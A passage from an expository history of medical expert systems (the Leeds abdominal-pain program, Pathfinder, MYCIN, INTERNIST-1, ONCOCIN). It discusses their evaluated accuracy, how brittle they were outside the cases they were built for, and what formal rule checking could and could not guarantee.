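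That trial ran from January to December 1971 on one surgical unit at the General Infirmary in Leeds and included emergency patients whose pain had begun within the previous week. The researchers gave the program the findings that the registrar, a surgeon in the middle years of training, had recorded on first seeing the patient. They kept the program's answer from the doctors treating the patient, then compared the program's and the doctors' diagnoses with the final one, which usually came from an operation.

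The program's first choice was correct in 279 of the 304 patients, or 91.8%. The registrars scored 77.0% on the same information. The most senior doctor to see each patient scored 79.6%, despite often arriving hours later, when the signs were clearer.

The program also made fewer serious mistakes than the senior doctors. It recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior doctors recognised 75. It misdiagnosed six patients with non-specific pain as having appendicitis, compared with 27 for the senior doctors. Surgeons performed more than twenty operations in which they found nothing to treat, and they watched six patients with appendicitis for over eight hours before deciding to operate.

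The researchers counted the eight patients whose diseases were not on the list as errors, along with two whose doctors could not agree on what to enter. Excluding all ten would have raised the score to 94.9%, but the researchers thought this unrealistic because a hospital can't know in advance that a patient's disease will be on the list.

The 91.8% figure still warrants caution. The program ran in the hospital where its builders had developed it, and their own staff handled the data. The final diagnosis was also less certain than the choice of subject suggests. For the 149 patients with non-specific pain, about half of the total, that diagnosis generally meant that the pain had gone away or that an operation had found nothing.

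Because the doctors did not see the program's answers, the comparison could not show whether using it would help patients. In 1974, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the doctors' own performance had improved during a trial that closed in August 1972. The share of appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and unnecessary operations dropped sharply. Both figures moved back towards their old levels after the trial. They suggested that doctors may have benefited from constant feedback on their diagnoses and from the discipline of describing patients to a computer. If so, some of the improvement did not depend on the program's probabilities.

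### Eight hospitals

Adams, Chan and colleagues, including de Dombal, tried to separate these effects in a much larger trial. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986) reports on 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight English hospitals. By then the program ran on small desktop computers and drew its probabilities from 6,000 patients in 13 countries.

In four of the hospitals, the researchers compared about a year without the program with two years in which doctors had it. In the other four, they divided 112 doctors into four groups, all of which filled in a structured form listing the findings to look for. One group had only the form, the second also had the program, the third had the form and regular feedback on their results, and the fourth had all three.

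Across the trial, the diagnostic accuracy of the first doctor to see the patient rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. The proportion of inflamed appendices that had already burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Serious mistakes in management, such as delaying necessary surgery by a day, fell from 0.9% of patients to 0.2%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, but that drop could easily have been due to chance.

These are large improvements in outcomes that matter to patients. But most of the evidence comes from comparing an earlier period with a later one, and doctors may take more care when they know researchers are studying them. Adams and colleagues thought the staggered start in the second set of hospitals dealt with this risk.

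The form accounted for much of the gain. With the form alone, initial accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. Doctors who also had the computer reached 64.8%, and every hospital averaged at least 68% when doctors had the form, the computer and feedback. In a statistical analysis, the form and the computer contributed about equally. Adams and colleagues called it "facile" to credit the computer with the whole improvement, because the package had also encouraged inexperienced doctors to work more carefully.

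The form, like the closed list of diseases, was expert-authored structure. Specialists had decided which findings a doctor should look for in every patient, but the form did not limit what the doctor could conclude. So about half of the benefit that Adams and colleagues measured for the form and the computer together came from fixing the questions in advance, without restricting the possible conclusions.

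The program's own accuracy was 68.2% in the 5,739 cases where it had been used and the final diagnosis was known. This was slightly better than the doctors who first saw the patients did with its help, but worse than the 74.2% that the surgical teams reached after tests and consultation. It was also more than 20 percentage points below the program's 1971 score in Leeds.

### Sutton's test in Scotland

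Accuracy was lower still in an independent test. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, ran the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals chosen to represent a range of practice. The program diagnosed 48% to 59% of cases correctly, depending on the hospital, and an amended version diagnosed 56% to 62% correctly. The doctors were correct in 65% of cases at all three hospitals. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

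In a review published earlier the same year, also titled *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton argued that the previous studies were poorly designed, biased and selectively reported. Sutton accepted that patients had done better after hospitals introduced the program, but attributed much of the effect to structured data collection and some of it to feedback, and wanted future work to concentrate on those rather than on the computer.

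De Dombal gave his general answer to comparisons of this kind in the title of a 1995 commentary on another test of diagnostic methods, *Computer-aided Diagnosis and Medical Decision Support are not Synonymous*. His team had argued from the start that nobody speaks of a stethoscope making a diagnosis, and that a doctor should likewise treat the program's probabilities as one more piece of evidence to follow up or disregard. Hasman quotes him as wanting such systems to concentrate on "complementing human weaknesses, instead of competing with human strengths".

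This is a fair reply to part of Sutton's case. A program that is right less often than doctors can still help them if it catches some of their mistakes and they can recognise when it is wrong. To test whether a program helps, researchers have to compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't, as Adams and colleagues did. Their results suggest that the computer helped more than the form alone, although a randomised trial would have been more convincing.

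However, the reply does not support a safety guarantee. If the doctor has to notice the program's errors, the safety comes from the doctor. A program that picks the wrong heading for roughly four patients in ten also fails the selection condition.

### Why the program did worse elsewhere

Different starting probabilities are one likely reason for the decline. Hasman notes that how many appendicitis cases a hospital sees depends partly on which patients family doctors send there. In the earlier example, two findings together were six times as common in appendicitis as in non-specific pain, which gave a 77% probability of appendicitis at the Leeds unit. At a hospital where non-specific pain is ten times as common as appendicitis, the same findings give odds of 0.6, or a probability of about 38%. A program using the Leeds frequencies would still report 77% there.

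The mix of patients varied between hospitals. Before the eight-hospital trial introduced the program, 51% of emergency department patients with abdominal pain at Leeds General Infirmary had non-specific pain, compared with 67% at Whipps Cross Hospital in London. Pooling records from 13 countries does not solve this, because the average may not match the mix at any particular hospital.

Doctors in different places also used the same words differently. Suppose that surgeons at one hospital record "severe tenderness" only when the patient can hardly bear to be touched, while those at another record it for any wince. The finding is much weaker evidence at the second hospital, but the program gives it the same weight. Hasman thought using the program under such circumstances could be dangerous, and reports that the system performed well in a new place only after a lot of extra work, including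 training for the doctors.

Experience and care in examining patients probably made a difference too. Registrars had supplied the findings in 1971, while the first doctors in the eight-hospital trial were more junior. Adams and colleagues gave this as the reason their results fell short of the original results.

Testing a Bayesian program in one hospital can't establish that it will select diagnoses well in another, even if the software stays the same, because its probabilities describe one group of patients as one group of doctors recorded them.

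Someone also had to decide which patients were suitable for the program. *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977) covered 1,537 people who came to the Leeds emergency department over 13 months, but excluded 341 of them before the comparison. Some had been in pain for more than a week, some had pain incidental to another condition, and some had no pain by the time they arrived. Researchers can make such exclusions afterwards, but a doctor using the program in daily practice has to make them on the spot. The coverage condition therefore depends on the doctor's judgement as well as on the authors' list.

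Adding diseases to the list improves coverage. The Leeds team tried extending the program to gynaecological disorders and dyspepsia, but Hasman reports that the wider scope made it perform worse. De Dombal concluded that a program of this type should handle a single area of medicine and, if possible, a single clinical problem. The coverage and selection conditions conflicted here because each added disease left fewer patients outside the list but gave the program another wrong diagnosis it could give the others.

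### Pathfinder and findings that go together

The Pathfinder project began in 1983, when researchers at Stanford started working with Bharat Nathwani, a pathologist at the University of Southern California who specialised in lymph nodes. Its list was much longer, with 25 benign diseases, 9 types of Hodgkin's lymphoma, 18 other lymphomas and 10 cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes from elsewhere.

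General pathologists needed help diagnosing lymphomas. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a study of almost 9,000 lymphomas in which specialists had to change the general pathologists' diagnosis in as many as 65% of cases for certain diseases. The specialists mostly agreed with each other, so Pathfinder had a clearer standard to meet than MYCIN did.

A pathologist using the program entered a few features seen under the microscope and got back a ranked list of diseases. The program could then suggest which feature to look at next. In one demonstration, three observations about the follicles (round clusters of cells) left several diseases possible. The program suggested checking for a certain type of cell, and when the pathologist reported that these cells were prominent, only the early phase of AIDS remained.

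The program at first used a scoring method that its builders had devised, inspired by Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability theory for handling uncertain evidence. Nathwani was fairly satisfied with the results. Heckerman (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, a late-1980s paper reissued that year, recalls that the team switched the program to Bayes' theorem without telling Nathwani, who was still running test cases. In Heckerman's formal comparison, the Bayesian method outperformed the other two methods.

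The first Bayesian version, Pathfinder 1, assumed that all findings were independent given the disease. Nathwani knew that this was false. In certain diseases, for example, a pathologist who finds abundant follicles is much more likely to find that the channels between them have been destroyed. Pathfinder 2 therefore used a Bayesian network, with arrows between findings that depend on each other. The rule for two such findings is

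$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid d) = P(x_1 \mid d) \times P(x_2 \mid x_1, d)$$

Suppose that half of the patients with disease $d$ have abundant follicles, and that 80% of these, but none of the others, also have destroyed channels. Destroyed channels then occur in 40% of patients with the disease, always together with abundant follicles. A program that assumed independence would multiply 0.5 by 0.4 and calculate that only 20% have both findings. It would therefore underestimate how strongly the pair supports the diagnosis.

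This accuracy requires many more probabilities. For each finding that depends on another, the builders need a separate set of probabilities for every value the other finding can take. Pathfinder 2 contained 74,854 probabilities. The builders could not get them from patient records, because some diseases were rare and some of the probabilities were around one in a million.

Heckerman devised two shortcuts. With a similarity network, the expert considered a few easily confused diseases at a time and drew a diagram of the findings that tell them apart. Software then merged the diagrams into one network. With a partition, the expert grouped the diseases for which a finding was equally likely and gave one probability for each group. The software could calculate 61,118 of the probabilities in this way, which left 13,736 for Nathwani to judge. Building Pathfinder 2 took about 85 hours, compared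 with 48 for Pathfinder 1, so he had at most about 22 seconds on average for each probability.

### What the network gained

Heckerman and Nathwani tested both versions on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani because they were difficult. A community pathologist entered the features. Nathwani then scored each version's probabilities from 0 to 10 for how well they matched his own beliefs, without knowing which version had produced them. Pathfinder 2 scored about one point higher on average, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

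Nathwani had also supplied the probabilities, so this part of the test mainly measured how well each version reproduced his opinion. A further analysis, which took into account the consequences of each wrong diagnosis for the patient, showed that the improvement was worth the extra 37 hours or so of work and that the program was at least as accurate as Nathwani.

Heckerman and Nathwani also looked for the causes of the biggest differences. Pathfinder 2 was clearly better in 12 cases, and modelling dependence contributed in eight of them. The pathologist had entered findings that depended on each other in only three of those eight. In the other five, Nathwani had given better probabilities because the network required narrower judgements from him. It is easier to judge the colour of a cell's interior for one disease and one type of cell than to average mentally over all the types.

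*The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs* (1994) tested several methods on 1,270 patients with abdominal pain that seemed to have a gynaecological cause. A similar refinement, allowing for dependence between findings, did not significantly improve on the simple formula. This may be because most of Pathfinder's gain came from helping an expert make better estimates, in which case a program that takes its probabilities from records would have less to gain.

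Another improvement concerned the wording of the list. Pathfinder 1 treated necrotizing lymphadenitis as a single disease, but it has two subtypes. One always involves dead tissue and sometimes has many plasma cells (a kind of immune cell). The other may have no dead tissue, but never has many plasma cells. A patient with many plasma cells and no dead tissue therefore can't have either subtype. Pathfinder 1 still kept the disease as a possible diagnosis, because each finding on its own was compatible with the combined entry. The experts had listed a real disease, but the entry was too broad for the independence assumption to hold.

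Another improvement came from correcting Nathwani's original claim that small clusters of a certain immune cell did not occur in most of the diseases. While evaluating Pathfinder 1, he came across them in unexpected places, so he watched for them in his daily work for a year and then revised the probabilities. Such mistakes are serious in a Bayesian program. If the expert assigns a finding zero probability in a disease, and a patient with that disease has the finding, the formula multiplies by zero and rules out the correct diagnosis, no matter how much other evidence supports it.

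The network also created new opportunities for error. Pathfinder 1 did clearly better in three cases, and Heckerman and Nathwani traced one of these to a maintenance error. When the expert changed a probability from zero to another value, a set of further probabilities became relevant, and someone had to remember to fill them in. Heckerman and Nathwani made this mistake several times even though they were watching for it.

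### Which wrong diagnosis is worse

As with influenza and meningitis, the less likely disease may matter more. If a pathologist mistakes Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis, a benign infection that can resemble it, the patient goes untreated while treatment might still work, and often dies. The opposite mistake leads to harsh treatment for a cancer the patient never had. Heckerman and colleagues therefore gave Pathfinder a second set of expert-authored numbers. For every pair of diseases, they recorded how bad it would be for a patient with the first to be diagnosed with the second. The 62 diseases give 3,844 combinations, including the correct diagnoses.

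They used Nathwani's preferences because he knew the consequences of the various mistakes, but they recognised that the preferences ought to be the patient's. Someone with a 90% chance of mononucleosis and a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease might want treatment at once or prefer to wait for clearer signs, and patients differ greatly in how they feel about the two risks. So the right output can differ for two people with identical findings, and medical knowledge entered in advance can't determine which one a given patient would choose.

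Pathfinder's recommended diagnoses depended on the patient's preferences, but its suggestions about which feature to examine next did not. Questioning every patient about their preferences would have taken too long, so the builders proposed that the program recommend only which feature to examine next.

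## Patients the authors did not provide for

Every patient in MYCIN's meningitis study had a disease the team had written rules for, but a hospital can't choose its patients that way. Under the coverage condition, a system must recognise any case its authors did not provide for.

### What makes a program brittle

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of AI, called most expert systems "brittle" in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (1984). He meant that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limitations. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) defines brittleness as the failure to produce reasonable outcomes just beyond the boundaries of a system's expertise. For patients, the danger is advice that gets much worse just outside the cases the authors provided for, often without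 warning. A program whose accuracy falls gradually as cases become more unusual is not brittle in this sense. If a program declines to advise on an unusual case, it satisfies the coverage condition, but the patient still needs help from somewhere else.

When a patient's disease is missing from its list, a program that divides all the probability among the listed diseases can give one of them a very high probability. McCarthy's example of a missing disease was Legionnaires' disease, which researchers came to understand only after MYCIN was finished.

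In other cases the disease is on the list, but the vocabulary has no term for the finding that would identify it. INTERNIST-1 had about 3,550 terms for findings but no way to record when each one occurred. The program therefore could not distinguish a fever that came before a rash from one that came after it.

A program can also have terms for both the disease and the findings but lack the background knowledge to use them sensibly, so it misses something any doctor would think of.

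The first of these gaps is sometimes easy to see. If a doctor typed the name of a bacterium that MYCIN didn't have, the program replied "unrecognized response". McCarthy called the program "very stubborn" for this, but the reply at least showed the doctor that something was wrong. A doctor who didn't already suspect that bacterium would not see the reply, because they would enter only ordinary findings, and the program would accept them all.

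### Two weeks of tetracycline

McCarthy's best-known example is a case of missing background knowledge. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over. *Expert Systems and Mathematical Logic* (McCarthy, 1989) explains that the damaged intestines lose fluid while the antibiotic works, and that this loss is likely to be fatal.

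Tetracycline was on the list and suited the organism, so MYCIN did well at matching drugs to bacteria, the task its authors had given it. The advice was still dangerous because it left out the treatment the patient needed first. MYCIN's terms covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and treatments, but not illness or death. It also did not predict what would happen to the patient, so it could not compare how long the drug would take with how long the patient had. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observe that MYCIN had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them, and that in systems of its type, the stored knowledge often does not specify its own limits.

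An expert could have fixed this example by adding a rule about fluids, but someone has to think of each rule. INTERNIST-1's authors entered roughly 6,500 relationships between findings, such as that a patient with infrequent menstrual periods must be female. The program's 3,550 terms form about 6.3 million pairs. Most are medically uninteresting, but nobody could have examined them all to find the ones that matter.

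Brachman and Levesque argue that no quantity of everyday facts makes a system behave reliably outside its expertise, because the system must also apply the right fact at the right time. They point to Cyc, a project that has collected millions of such facts over decades.

McCarthy traced the difficulty to how people build formal theories. They first decide which phenomena to include, and if something new turns up, they have to change the theory from outside. He imagined cycling home across the Stanford campus and meeting a herd of sheep, which had never happened to him. He could take another road, walk his bicycle through the herd or ask someone when the sheep would be gone. A formal model of campus cycling would not include sheep, so a robot cyclist would need general knowledge of animals and people to cope with the herd.

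### What the doctor can be expected to know

McCarthy did not think the cholera example settled whether MYCIN was usable. He conceded that a physician would presumably know the diarrhoea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. He also suspected that programmers underrate their users, and that this habit might partly explain the fear that doctors would be misled.

In the discussion after the lecture, printed in McCarthy's *Common Sense Reasoning*, an audience member argued that for the patient to be safe, at least two of the program, the physician and the patient must have common sense. McCarthy replied that with MYCIN "the physician is supposed to supply the common sense", and that it was unclear whether the program needed it too.

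The concession is reasonable for cholera, because the disease's most dangerous effect is easy to see, but less so for the patients a doctor is most likely to need help with. Most of the prescribers in the meningitis study missed the tuberculous case, which MYCIN caught because its authors had provided for it. If its authors had forgotten tuberculosis, many of MYCIN's users would have missed it too.

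An exchange from April 1981 shows a less extreme gap than cholera. Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's main author, ran the program on a four-month-old girl in hospital and sent a colleague the result. Her spinal fluid was mildly abnormal, with no bacteria visible under the microscope. MYCIN concluded that a virus was the likely cause and recommended no antibiotics, only "supportive therapy" and another sample of spinal fluid within 8 to 24 hours. Her doctors had already started two antibiotics.

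Shortliffe (1981), in *what MYCIN says*, explained that the difference arose because "MYCIN knows nothing about infections at other sites". The doctors thought the child very probably had a urinary tract infection, and this had influenced them as much as her spinal fluid had. Without that suspicion, waiting might have been reasonable. MYCIN's advice was therefore defensible for meningitis alone, but the child might have had both infections. The printed recommendation included no warning that it left out the possible urinary tract infection. Shortliffe added the warning in his message, worried that the output might otherwise "raise more questions than it answers".

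The program had asked whether the doctors suspected an infection at a site from which they had taken no culture. The user typed "no", which seems inconsistent with the doctors' suspicion about the urinary tract. A "yes" would have recorded that suspicion, but a program with no rules about urinary infections could have done little with it. The exchange doesn't include the child's eventual diagnosis, so it does not show that following MYCIN would have harmed her.

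### How INTERNIST-1 scored diseases

INTERNIST-1's developers tried to solve the coverage problem by including as much of internal medicine as they could. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base of more than 500 diseases that had taken 15 person-years of work. Each disease had a profile listing the findings that can occur with it.

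The authors gave every finding in a disease profile two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, indicated how strongly the finding should suggest the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, indicated how often patients with the disease have the finding. Each finding also had an import, from 1 to 5, which indicated how important it was to explain that finding in any patient.

The program converted these ratings into points:

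- For each finding that the disease explained, it added 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80 points, depending on the evoking strength.
- For each finding that the disease should have produced but the patient did not have, it subtracted 1, 4, 7, 15 or 30 points, depending on the frequency.
- For each of the patient's findings that the disease did not explain, it subtracted 2, 6, 10, 20 or 40 points, depending on the import.

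A disease could also earn a bonus if it was linked to one the program had already diagnosed.

A patient who has been drinking might also have jaundice and spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, these findings are worth 10, 4 and 10 points, for a total of 24. Most people with the disease have a fever, so the program subtracts 15 if this patient has none. It subtracts another 10 for one unexplained finding of medium importance, which makes the final score −1.

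The program could still make the diagnosis despite such a low score. It compared the leading disease only with its competitors, the diseases that could explain much the same findings. If the leader was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest competitor, or had no competitor, the program accepted it. The authors chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease. They wrote that "the absolute score of the diagnosis does not matter." INTERNIST-1 therefore shared the Bayesian programs' weakness with unlisted diseases, although it did not use Bayes' rule.

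If several diseases still had close scores after all the useful questions, the program deferred, displaying them in order of score with a note that it could not decide between them. This helps when two listed diseases are hard to tell apart. But a patient with an unlisted disease may match one listed disease much better than the rest, and the program would then make a definite diagnosis.

### Nineteen cases out of 42

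The 1982 evaluation used difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1969. In each, an invited expert discussed the case before a pathologist revealed the diagnosis. Miller and colleagues rejected 23 of the 42 cases they reviewed because at least one major diagnosis was missing from the program's list. They estimated that the list covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a typical case has three such diagnoses and each has a 75% chance of being listed, all three would be listed in about 42% of cases ($0.75^3$).

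The remaining 19 cases had 43 major diagnoses between them. A tentative diagnosis counted as correct only if the right disease was at the top of the list.

| | Correct, definite | Correct, tentative | Missed | Incorrect diagnoses offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERNIST-1 | 17 | 8 | 18 | 11 |
| Hospital doctors | 23 | 5 | 15 | 13 |
| Expert discussants | 29 | 6 | 8 | 13 |

The program found 58% of the diagnoses, compared with 65% for the hospital doctors and 81% for the discussants. It offered slightly fewer wrong diagnoses than the hospital doctors did. This was a strong result for such a simple scoring method on cases that journal editors had chosen for their difficulty, but Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

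They had rejected the 23 cases because a program can't find a disease that isn't in its knowledge base, so including them would have been unfair. Excluding them makes sense for judging how well the program chose from its list, but they are the most informative part of the study for the coverage condition. The program could not have diagnosed any of them completely, and Miller and colleagues say the missing diseases were neither rarer nor more complex than the listed ones.

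Setting aside the missing diseases still left other gaps. In one case, a mass was pressing on the patient's stomach. The program could not represent whether the mass came from the pancreas or the liver, and it diagnosed liver cancer instead of pancreatitis. Two failures arose because the program could not recognise severity. Miller and colleagues also blamed missing or incorrect entries in the profiles, the program's inability to reason about time, and faults in the scoring.

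The most frequent fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. Once the program accepted a diagnosis, it treated every finding in that disease's profile as explained and ignored it from then on. In one case it diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, and attributed the patient's low potassium to it. Low potassium can help bring on that condition, so the program should have looked for a separate cause. This fault could hide an unexplained finding, which is one of the few signs that a patient has something the program has not considered.

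Larger profiles would not have solved all of this. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* describes programs that match findings to profiles as virtually unable to cope with variations in how a disease appears. They also could not follow a disease as it developed, or allow for how a second disease or an earlier treatment had changed the patient's condition. The authors may therefore not have provided for a patient even if every disease and every finding is on the lists.

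### Four programs on 105 cases

By the 1990s doctors could buy several broad diagnostic programs, including QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1. Berner and colleagues (1994) compared QMR with Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel in *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems*. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered the cases using the vocabulary that each program's developer had provided, so a finding without a suitable term could not influence the result.

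The four programs' proportions of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%, and no program was best on every measure. On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had considered reasonable for a case. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of and judged relevant once they saw them.

These extra suggestions are a good reason for a doctor to consult such a program. They also show that a group of experts can leave relevant diseases off a list even when considering a particular patient. The people who write a knowledge base have to list the relevant diseases for patients they have never seen.

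### Narrowing the scope

One remedy is to build programs for smaller areas of medicine. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's builders recommended their method for problems with a narrow scope and a "closed world", meaning a limited vocabulary that still covers everything the user needs to describe. They also wanted the program to interpret the data once rather than revise its conclusions as new data came in. A cholera patient who is losing fluid by the hour does not fit that description, even though MYCIN's vocabulary included the bacterium.

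Narrowing a program's scope makes it easier for the authors to cover what is inside it, but leaves more patients outside. Someone must then decide which patients are suitable, as doctors had to do with the Leeds abdominal pain program, and this can be difficult. For example, it was reasonable to consult MYCIN about the infant in 1981 because possible meningitis was within its scope, but her suspected urinary infection was outside it.

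The remedy works best when the input determines the program's scope. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists interpreting lung-function tests as one of the few clinical tasks where rule-based systems had proved practical. A program that does this receives a known set of measurements, and its users don't expect it to detect a bladder infection. Most of the successes, however, were outside medicine, in tasks such as finding faults in telephone networks, where a missed fault is easier to tolerate than a missed diagnosis.

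### Adding an output for "outside my competence"

The authors could also add an output warning the doctor that the case is outside the program's competence, but they would need a rule for when to display it. INTERNIST-1 already stored import values that could have helped. An import of 5 meant that one of the final diagnoses had to explain the finding, so the program could have displayed a warning whenever such a finding was left unexplained. It could also have required a minimum score before accepting any diagnosis.

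Such warnings can reduce the danger considerably. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease that isn't on the list, and that a warning appears for 80% of them but also for 10% of the other 950. The program issues 135 warnings, of which 40 are justified, and diagnoses the remaining 865 patients. Ten of those 865, or 1.2%, have an unlisted disease, compared with 5% without warnings. A more sensitive warning would miss fewer patients with unlisted diseases but send away more patients whom the program could have helped.

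No choice of warning rule can catch every unforeseen case, because the rule can use only what the vocabulary allows the doctor to enter. Let $e(p)$ be the entries for patient $p$, and let $g$ be the program's fixed procedure for turning entries into an output. Then for any two patients,

$$e(p_1) = e(p_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(e(p_1)) = g(e(p_2))$$

Suppose one patient has a form of pneumonia on the program's list of diseases, and another has Legionnaires' disease, which is not on the list. If the doctor enters the same findings for both, the program must either diagnose both or diagnose neither. If it diagnoses neither, it fails a patient it was built to help. If it diagnoses both, it gives the second patient a wrong diagnosis without warning.

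A program can recognise an unforeseen case only if something in the entries distinguishes it from the cases its authors meant it to handle. This could be an unknown word, an odd combination of findings or an unexplained result. If the program's vocabulary can't express the difference, as INTERNIST-1's couldn't express the timing of a fever, the program can't infer it from the entries.

The authors could widen the vocabulary by adding an item such as "the patient has an important finding that is not listed". The program could then decline the case, but only if the doctor had noticed that the finding mattered. MYCIN's question about infections at other sites worked in much the same way, and in the infant's case the answer was "no".

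Handing doubtful cases to a person has the same weakness if the program decides which cases are doubtful. Having a person review every case avoids that, but how much it helps depends on what the reviewer can see. A doctor at the bedside can notice things the program has no term for. A specialist who sees only what was entered into the program can bring more knowledge to it, and would certainly order fluids for cholera, but could not tell the two pneumonia patients apart any better than the program.

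## What checking the rules can prove

People found the failures described so far by running cases through a program, but such testing can't show that no failures remain. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe warned in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982) that builders can rarely guarantee a fully debugged knowledge base, "even after hundreds of test runs". They wrote a program that examined the rules themselves, without using patient cases. MYCIN's builders had conceded that they could not prove its conclusions correct, but a computer can exhaustively check a rule set for narrower properties, such as whether any two rules contradict each other and whether every combination of findings leads to an answer.

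Contradictions affect the selection condition, because two different doses for the same patient can't both be right. Missing answers affect coverage. Currency and use depend on facts outside the rules, so checking the rules can't establish them.

### ONCOCIN and the written protocols

The rules belonged to ONCOCIN, a program that advised on chemotherapy at Stanford's cancer clinic. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, its design began in July 1979 and the clinic first used it in May 1981. Its patients had joined trials comparing cancer treatments, and each trial had a protocol, a document that specified the drugs, doses and tests and when to change them. In *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues describe protocols of 40 to 60 pages, some involving eight to ten drugs. A major cancer centre might use 30 to 60 protocols at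 once. No doctor could remember all this, but doctors in a busy clinic often relied on memory.

Protocols suited an expert system because much of the knowledge was already written down. Much of the work on MYCIN had gone into encoding knowledge that nobody understood well. The ONCOCIN team needed only a month to encode Stanford's most complex protocol, for a type of lung cancer.

The rules could also be definite. For the first treatment cycle after an aborted one, one rule set the dose at 75% of the previous dose, unless the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose. The rule had no certainty factor, and once a rule had supplied a value, the program tried no other rules for that value.

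Shortliffe and colleagues found that every protocol had "important loopholes and exceptions". Under the lymphoma protocols, for example, doctors were to consider replacing the drug vincristine if it proved significantly toxic, but the decision was theirs. Stanford's oncologists wrote extra rules for unusual situations, so the knowledge base contained their judgement as well as the text of the protocols.

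After examining the patient, the doctor spent five to seven minutes at the terminal using ONCOCIN instead of filling in a paper form. The program recommended doses, tests and a date for the next visit. The doctor could change any of these and made the final decision.

### Eight combinations

The rule checker first sorted the rules into sets. Each set determined one value in one context, such as the dose of a particular drug within a particular drug combination. For each set, the checker found all the conditions that the rules mentioned, listed every combination of their values, and recorded which rules applied to each combination. It then looked for four kinds of fault, defined in a 1984 version of the paper by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*:

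- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation but give conflicting results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so whenever it applies, the other applies too.
- Missing rule: a situation requires a result, but no rule supplies it.

The published example concerns the dose of cytoxan in a drug combination called CVP. Someone had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether this had introduced errors. The dose depended on whether the patient's blood counts were good enough for a full dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle since significant radiation treatment. These three yes-or-no conditions give $2^3 = 8$ combinations. The doses are in milligrams per square metre of body surface.

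| Blood counts good enough? | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle since radiation? | Dose given by the rules | Fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 250 | None |
| No | Yes | Yes | 250, reduced for low counts (from two rules) | Redundancy |
| Yes | Yes | No | Previous dose plus 50 | None |
| No | Yes | No | No rule | Missing rule |
| Yes | No | Yes | 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower | None |
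| No | No | Yes | One rule: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower. Another rule: the same, reduced for low counts | Conflict |
| Yes | No | No | Previous dose plus 50 | None |
| No | No | No | No rule | Missing rule |

The rule that adds 50 to the previous dose applies to every patient with good counts but is a default the program tries only if the ordinary rules fail. So it doesn't conflict with the rule that gives 250 in the first row.

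The conflict could have harmed a patient. Suppose the previous dose was 200 and the patient's blood counts are low enough to require halving it. One rule gives 200 and the other gives 100. The rule that gives 200 is probably the mistake, because it treats a patient with low counts like one with good counts, but the checker could report only that the two rules disagreed. The redundant pair was harmless at the time, but it would cause trouble if someone later revised one rule and forgot the other.

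Both missing rules concern patients with low blood counts who have not recently had radiation. The checker could print each missing rule in English with the dose left blank, and an expert had to fill it in.

Suwa and colleagues ran the checker periodically while building the knowledge base and found rules their oncology expert had overlooked. Most of the conflicts and redundancies arose because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table.

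The checker also raised false alarms, because it flagged every combination of conditions that had no rule, including impossible ones. Such a checker would report a missing rule for pregnant men, for instance, so an expert had to review its reports. One false alarm led to an improvement when the team discussed why the combination made no sense and realised that several yes-or-no conditions were really different values of a single condition.

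### Complete but wrong

If a table has no gaps or conflicts, its rules give exactly one answer for every combination of the listed conditions. This is a limited safety guarantee. It covers every patient the table describes, including cases nobody has tested, but it does not show that the answer is medically right.

A builder could fill both gaps in the cytoxan table with one default rule that sets the dose at 250 for every patient no other rule covers. The checker would then report no missing rules. But every patient affected would have low blood counts and would get the full dose of a drug that can lower those counts further.

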